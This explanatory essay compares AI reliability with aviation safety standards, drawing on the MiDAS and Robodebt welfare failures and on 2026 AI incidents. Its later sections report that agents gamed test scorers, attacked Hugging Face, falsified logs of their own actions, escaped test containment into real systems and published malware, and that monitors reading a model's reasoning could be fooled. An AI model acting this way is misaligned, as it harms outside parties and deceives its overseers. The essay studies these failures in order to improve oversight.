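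It is unclear how thoroughly the agency tested MiDAS before launch, but it had warnings. According to a 2021 ruling by the District Court, the tender called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG, the consulting firm that helped write it, had separately recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions. Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy group, testified that his advice against the fraud rules "went unheeded". He had not reviewed whether income spreading was legal. Government Technology carried a report that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, because of a fault in importing data. Officials should have known about the fault more than a year before they stopped letting MiDAS decide alone.

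Michigan later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself. A tiny test would have exposed the problem. If an investigator had properly checked five of these findings, chosen at random, the chance of all five being right would have been 0.15⁵, or about one in 13,000. The state could have discovered its error rate in a few days, whereas an aircraft maker cannot observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

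### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known figure, 93%, comes from an official check of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count, from a review of 62,784 unappealed fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

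| Who decided | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals in total, or 70% of the findings. In most of these cases, the state had overpaid a claimant who had not intended fraud. This matters because the heavy penalties were for fraud.

The 44% error rate shows that having a person sign off on decisions does not solve the problem. Staff could apply the same rules as MiDAS, and a person who faithfully applies a bad rule will make the same mistake as the computer. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure exactly how much the investigators helped, because they may have received different kinds of cases.

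### Robodebt

Australia began its scheme in 2015 to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which resembles Michigan's income spreading but uses a whole year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it assumed many people had stable earnings all year. This is especially unlikely for students, because the Australian tax year starts in July, partway through the academic year.

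Suppose a student earns nothing from July to December while receiving benefits, then leaves benefits and earns A$26,000 from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The formula then produces an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, for a total debt of A$5,850, although the student actually owes nothing.

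According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government piloted Robodebt and expanded it in later budgets, although income averaging did not produce accurate results. A pilot can show that debt letters bring in money without showing that the recipients owed it. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

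By the time the scheme ended in November 2019, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is about A$4,000 a person. An error rate like Michigan's is harder to state because some of those people probably did owe something, and an average could not establish how much.

### Why the errors stayed hidden

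Appeals resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. Many people missed the 30-day deadline to appeal because they did not know that the state had accused them. MiDAS mailed notices to old addresses or posted them to online accounts that some people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. Some claimants said they learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund.

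Even a prompt appeal did not always stop collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency billed Grant Bauserman for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, the agency declared its decisions "null and void".

The results of the appeals that did go ahead were a strong warning sign. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit in which only 8% of appeals ended with a confirmed finding of fraud. Appeals probably exaggerated the error rate somewhat, since innocent people are more likely to appeal, but the rate was very high either way, because the state later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The backlog of appeals was another warning sign. FOX 17's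 *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that it peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had begun to grow before MiDAS launched.

The state's financial incentive was the opposite of an airline's. A crash costs an airline money, but each false accusation brought the state money unless someone made it pay the money back. Michigan Public reported that the state's fund for penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. Not all of the fund's growth came from false accusations.

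Australia also struggled to learn from individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision helped only one claimant, and the government kept using the formula against everyone else. An FAA repair order, by contrast, covers every aircraft of a type.

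### Did the safeguards work?

Both governments abandoned these methods and paid people back, though only after long delays. Optimists can therefore reply that courts, auditors and inquiries did their job.

| Event | Date | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan stops computer-only fraud findings | August 2015 | 1 year 10 months |
| Michigan's first review finds 93% of findings wrong | December 2016 | 3 years 2 months |
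| Court approves Michigan's main settlement | January 2024 | 10 years 3 months |
| Australia stops raising debts from averages alone | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
| Royal commission reports on Robodebt | July 2023 | 8 years |

Air-accident investigators normally publish a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish within a year. They start without waiting for a victim to complain. In the 22 months before Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases automatically, it issued an average of about 2,000 fraud findings a month that it later reversed. Stopping a year earlier would have prevented about 24,000 of them.

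Officials also stopped both systems before the courts did. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the Michigan agency's director, testified that she ended the automatic findings because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Auditors had already examined MiDAS by then. The month after she ended the findings, the US Department of Labor told her that a computer was not allowed to make these decisions, and she replied that the regulations contained no such limit. A lawsuit later forced the state to suspend collections and review old cases. In Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, says that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it for almost three more years, and stopped relying on averaging alone while a challenge was before the Federal Court. It set up the royal commission in 2022, too late to do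 more than explain the failure.

Courts did more to compensate people. Michigan began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. In 2022 its Supreme Court ruled that victims could also seek damages from the state, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a further $20 million. Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people would share it, or roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. By then, according to Carr, people had lost homes and gone bankrupt.

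The officials were harder to hold responsible. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. It found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful.

The Australian commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found Robodebt to be "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. SBS reported that the commission preferred higher welfare payments to a compensation scheme, which it thought would be too complex. The government had agreed in 2020 to refund debts and settle a class action, and in 2025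 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

### Old methods, fast adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute relies partly on a survey of about 50 predictive applications. Most used regression, a standard statistical method, with a small number of hand-picked variables. A few used newer methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none used transformers, the design behind large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason for the slow adoption of newer methods.

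The survey comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. The paper defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures. For example, the program COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. MiDAS and Robodebt fall outside this definition because they judged what people had already done.

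Both systems fit the finding that governments use old methods, but they weaken the inference that governments do so out of caution. Michigan chose some of the simplest technology available, then used it to accuse people, fine them and start collecting the money without anyone checking. Governments can also choose old methods because they are cheap, or because officials think they understand them and see no need for a trial. An institution can give an old method a lot of power, and the survey measured only how new the methods were.

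The survey documents the slow adoption of new methods, but Wang and colleagues also write in it that predictive optimization "has proliferated widely". They argue that people should treat any use of it as illegitimate by default unless the developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they were predicting the spread of advanced AI, which benefits agencies may still take decades to adopt. They may be right. But the four-step argument also depends on the risk of serious errors delaying a system until it is reliable, and that risk did not delay the systems in Michigan and Australia.

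### Have the rules become stricter?

Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. This would have prevented the worst MiDAS findings, though perhaps not those in which an investigator applied the same rules as the computer.

The state has also tested the replacement for MiDAS at length. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2025) planned two rounds of user testing, each lasting more than three months. Before user testing, it required staff to run every planned test of how the system's parts worked together, with a 90% pass rate. It introduced the system in two phases, partly to allow more focused testing. These are improvements, but a 90% pass rate on software tests does not mean that 90% of decisions about claimants will be right. Measuring the accuracy of those decisions would require experienced staff to judge a sample of real cases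 independently.

Amsterdam trained a machine-learning model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and tried to remove bias from it. In a 2023 pilot, the model was still biased and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. One city's decision is weak evidence of how governments in general behave, but it shows that a benefits agency can find such problems before full use if it looks for them.

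In Australia, the royal commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The European Union's AI Act goes further by classing as high-risk AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. But the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A European government could probably use Robodebt's formula without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, although data protection law would still restrict decisions made entirely by computer.

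## General-purpose models and AI agents

Michigan used MiDAS for a single job, so checking a handful of its decisions would have exposed the fault. A general-purpose model may write a birthday message for one person, check a contract for another, and run as an agent with access to a company's servers. Developers cannot test every use people will find for it. Critics of the comparison with aviation say developers have settled for far weaker assurance.

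### What a developer must show before release

No regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve a general-purpose model before people can use it. The developer decides whether to release it, mostly under a policy it wrote itself. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and calls for stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By November the public could use a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

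A regulator certifying an airliner wants to know how often the flight controls will fail. OpenAI's framework mainly covers how much damage a model could do and which safeguards might prevent it. It has no equivalent of aviation's standard of one failure per billion hours.

The laws in force in late 2026 mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January. According to the news site TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, which can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according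 to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026), so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of its revenue.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice suggests how. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how it complies with both laws. The framework's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. This limit matters because the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before the models involved were released.

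The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

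The critics are right about procedure, because a company can meet these requirements without showing that its model fails less often than an agreed rate.

### Why the failure rates are hard to compare

Outside testers do publish failure rates. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its figures appear in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Gray Swan, a security start-up, measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

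| Model | Wrong guesses, as a share of questions it did not answer correctly | Test runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | – | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | – | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | – | 62.8% |

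GPT-6.2 Astra had the worst result on one test and the best on the other, so a buyer who looked at only one could badly misjudge it.

These percentages look dreadful beside one failure in a billion hours, but they count different things. The guessing rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. To find how often it gives a wrong answer overall, a reader also needs its accuracy:

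*share of questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate*

If a model answered 60% of questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest, it would get about 24% of all questions wrong. If it instead guessed on 4% of the rest, it would get fewer than 2% of all questions wrong.

Comparing cheating with aviation's figure takes two more numbers, the number of tasks an agent does in an hour and the share of cheats that end in disaster:

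*disasters per hour = tasks per hour × cheating rate × share of cheats that end in disaster*

If an agent does one task an hour and cheats in 0.8% of them, it would meet aviation's standard only if no more than one cheat in 8 million ended in disaster. For an agent that cheats in 62.8% of tasks, the limit would be one in 628 million. Nobody has measured the actual share of cheats that end in disaster, but it is presumably close to zero for an agent that sorts photographs and much higher for one that controls a power station.

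The tests overstate how often a model cheats in ordinary work if their scenarios offer more chances to cheat, and understate it if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

It would be wrong to say that AI is millions of times less reliable than an airliner, but no test of this size could show that it is nearly as reliable. By the rule of three, even 3,000 runs without cheating would support only a cheating rate below one in 1,000.

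### A billion users, and a new model every few weeks

More than a billion people use AI. If each made one request a week, developers would see 3 billion requests in three weeks, while the world's jets need about 38 years to fly 3 billion hours. A request is much shorter than a flight-hour, but if each took three minutes, the same users would still reach 3 billion hours in a little over a year.

This much use also makes rare failures common. A failure that occurs once in a billion requests would happen about once a week, while one that disables one type of aircraft system once in a billion flight hours would happen about once every 13 years across the whole jet fleet.

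Exposure on this scale could show that a model's failure rate is very low if people noticed the failures and the model stayed the same, but models change quickly. Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Users are also divided among several companies and versions, so developers will replace many models before they have a long record.

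An old model's record applies to a new model only to the extent that the two are similar, and the evidence on how similar they are is mixed. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Argon, on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but its guessing rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. A customer who relied on Argon's record would have expected Carbon to guess less than it did. Newer models did better when Anthropic simulated one of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

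Lower rates are welcome, but such large changes in either direction make it hard to predict a model's behaviour from its predecessor's. Aviation regulators can make such predictions because manufacturers change so little between aircraft, whereas AI developers try to make each new model substantially more capable.

Ways of improving safety may carry over from one model to the next better than safety records do. Anthropic found that adding more training exercises designed to encourage good behaviour reduced one of the faults behind its incidents. It can use those exercises, and the new tests it wrote afterwards, on later models. Experience with one model can help make the next one safer, but it does not show how safe the next one is.

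### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

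Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents joined the attack even though they had noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

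The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Air-accident investigators don't have this problem, because an aircraft does not alter its own flight recorder data.

Anthropic had a different kind of failure, in which a set-up mistake left its models connected to the internet while they worked alone on exercises in breaking into a practice machine. The models had been told they had no internet access. On 30 July, after checking 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, in runs that its first search had missed. It found nothing else as serious in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts.

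In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. It stopped only when researchers reran the episode with unambiguous proof. Anthropic had said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. In September it withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, but said it had found no attempt at concealment.

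Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

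Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Most of the other runs probably never put a model in the same position. When Anthropic recreated that position for Mythos 5, the model usually behaved harmfully. A system with a low average failure rate can still fail almost every time in particular conditions, so the average understates the risk to users who meet those conditions.

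Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release tests that its models might behave this badly, because it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. This is another example of Downer's problem of relevance, since nobody had thought to include the condition that mattered.

A backup monitor that depends on a model's account of events will often be wrong when the model is, a problem that designers of redundant aircraft systems would recognise. Anthropic later tried monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the events as not real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, caught the behaviour reliably.

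The incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI does harm mainly once people deploy it. Hugging Face was not a customer in this evaluation and had not adopted the agents that attacked it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that running thousands of agents near live networks is a kind of deployment, and that the damage was limited. Still, a model can harm a slow and careful institution that has never used it, even before the developer has released it. In aviation, by contrast, even a prototype needs a regulator's permission before it flies.

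### Pauses, safety cases and a lawsuit

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as background: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune.

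The Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to a pause if a model reached that threshold, so a company's own rules can evidently restrain it. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. There was good reason to update it, because much of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Still, an AI company can change the rules it sets for itself, whereas an airline cannot rewrite its own airworthiness rules.

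OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access despite the first round of fixes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

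OpenAI has started to use safety cases, as Waymo does for its software releases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace these to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. A safety case applies only to a given context, so it is hard to write one for a general-purpose model that people will use in contexts its developer never considered. OpenAI has begun with training, where the context is easier to define because the developer controls the surroundings.

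OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

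Anthropic took precautions without a new incident to prompt them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

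Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Both claims can be true, because a delay can hurt a company's business considerably while other research continues. The estimate of two to three days matters more for institutions that need time to adapt.

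California sued OpenAI on 16 November, in the first serious attempt to impose consequences from outside. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The lawsuit began four months after the attack, but it could take years to finish. If the state wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, but until then the case doesn't require them to change anything.

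### Faster than aviation, but by invitation

OpenAI's pause became public five weeks after the attack, and METR published its findings eight days later. Anthropic wrote tests inspired partly by OpenAI's incident, so one company learned from another's failure within two months. Aviation took decades to reach that point. The AI companies have also published embarrassing details, whereas the US agency that investigated early air crashes had a policy of keeping its findings secret.

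This looks like the beginning of recursive practice, in which developers find failures, correct them and test the next model for the same faults. The main weakness is that each company still controls most of the investigation into itself.

METR's work at OpenAI shows how much such work depends on the company's cooperation. Three researchers spent six days on the premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove anything that was not already public. The scope excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

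METR says OpenAI was forthcoming and removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report says so. METR also acknowledges that its staff knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their editorial judgements, though they stand by their findings. Air-accident investigators don't have this concern because they don't need an airline's invitation to investigate.

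According to The Decoder, METR says a proper investigation should also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably work, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation closer to this. METR will have eight weeks, which both sides can extend, and access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

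A cause can be hard to find even with full access. Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single origin. It has better test results and a plausible explanation for them, but no evidence as definite as the cracks around the Comet's windows.

In the summer of 2026, at least four AI companies found that their models had entered outside systems during tests, and each decided for itself what to do about it. Aviation regulators order repairs to every aircraft of a type, but no one ordered repairs across the AI industry.

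Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself, and points out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His suspicion is reasonable, but the companies are also asking for laws that would bind them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies with employee-like access. OpenAI has asked Congress for national requirements and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

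Amodei also argues that obeying such laws should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability is vital but not sufficient. Aviation combines liability with certification, which can stop a dangerous product before it causes the kind of failure that companies are sued for.

For now, the AI field is learning faster than aviation but much less independently, and hardly any of its lessons are binding. If legislators accept these proposals, the field could build in a few years what took aviation half a century. Companies might become less keen on strict rules once those rules cost them money.

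### The outages of November 2026

When several large computer systems failed in one week, some people blamed AI. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November for nearly 24 hours, and JPMorgan Chase's banking systems failed for hours on 16 November. The FAA's ground stop, which officials traced to a router, came between those two failures.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, reports that Microsoft blamed its outage on a software bug introduced in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and said AI agents were not involved. Chase also blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the problem to an update the bank had released that day. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI was the cause, repeating the theory of a contact he would not name. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, said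 he had the same intuition and doubted that the companies were being fully candid, but neither man offered proof.

A more plausible explanation is that AI contributed indirectly. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a Washington Sun report that banks and the National Security Agency had told Congress that old systems were being overloaded by security updates, which were rushed because AI had become so good at finding flaws. The headline overstates this evidence, and the explanation fits Chase's failed update better than Microsoft's July bug.

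If it is right, these institutions were failing because they were changing their systems faster than they could safely manage, in response to other people's capable AI, rather than because they had adopted unreliable AI themselves. A bank can wait ten years before it lets a model approve loans, but it has to fix a flaw much sooner once a model has found it.

### Availability, use and who pays for errors

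Optimists can accept most of this and still expect slow change in consequential domains, because people can have access to AI without relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the share of US adults who had adopted generative AI after two years was twice the share who had adopted personal computers after three. But computers were expensive and chatbots can be free, so many people who try a chatbot hardly use it.

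Figures from 2026 give this argument some support. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% daily. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

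Spending, however, has grown quickly. Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed to 47%, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Customers were evidently doing more than trying the product. Revenue doesn't measure how much of the work was consequential. Surveys that count users, though, would miss a small number of firms running thousands of agents.

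Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that unreliable agents won't be worth using. They describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task but can't be trusted to do it every time. The gap is worse for long jobs because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found only slow progress on reliability, which supports this argument.

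That study came out before the models that Gray Swan tested in December, which ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% on cheating alone. With differences that large, slow average progress matters less to a buyer who can choose the best model. Companies can also make money from an agent that is often wrong. It pays whenever

*saving per task > error rate × cost of each error to the owner*

An agent that saves $20 per task and gets one task in ten wrong is worth using if the average error costs its owner less than $200. A travel company might accept that error rate, but a hospital that had to pay for every injury would not. This supports the optimists' claim that expensive errors delay adoption.

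But the calculation includes only errors that cost the owner money, and MiDAS's errors brought Michigan money. An agent that handles insurance claims could be profitable for the same reason if the customers it wrongly refuses rarely appeal. A firm in that position has little financial reason to wait for a better model.

Some consequential uses of AI also need no business case. For example, people who ask a chatbot about chest pain do not need anyone's approval to rely on the answer, and a survey of company profits will not include this use.
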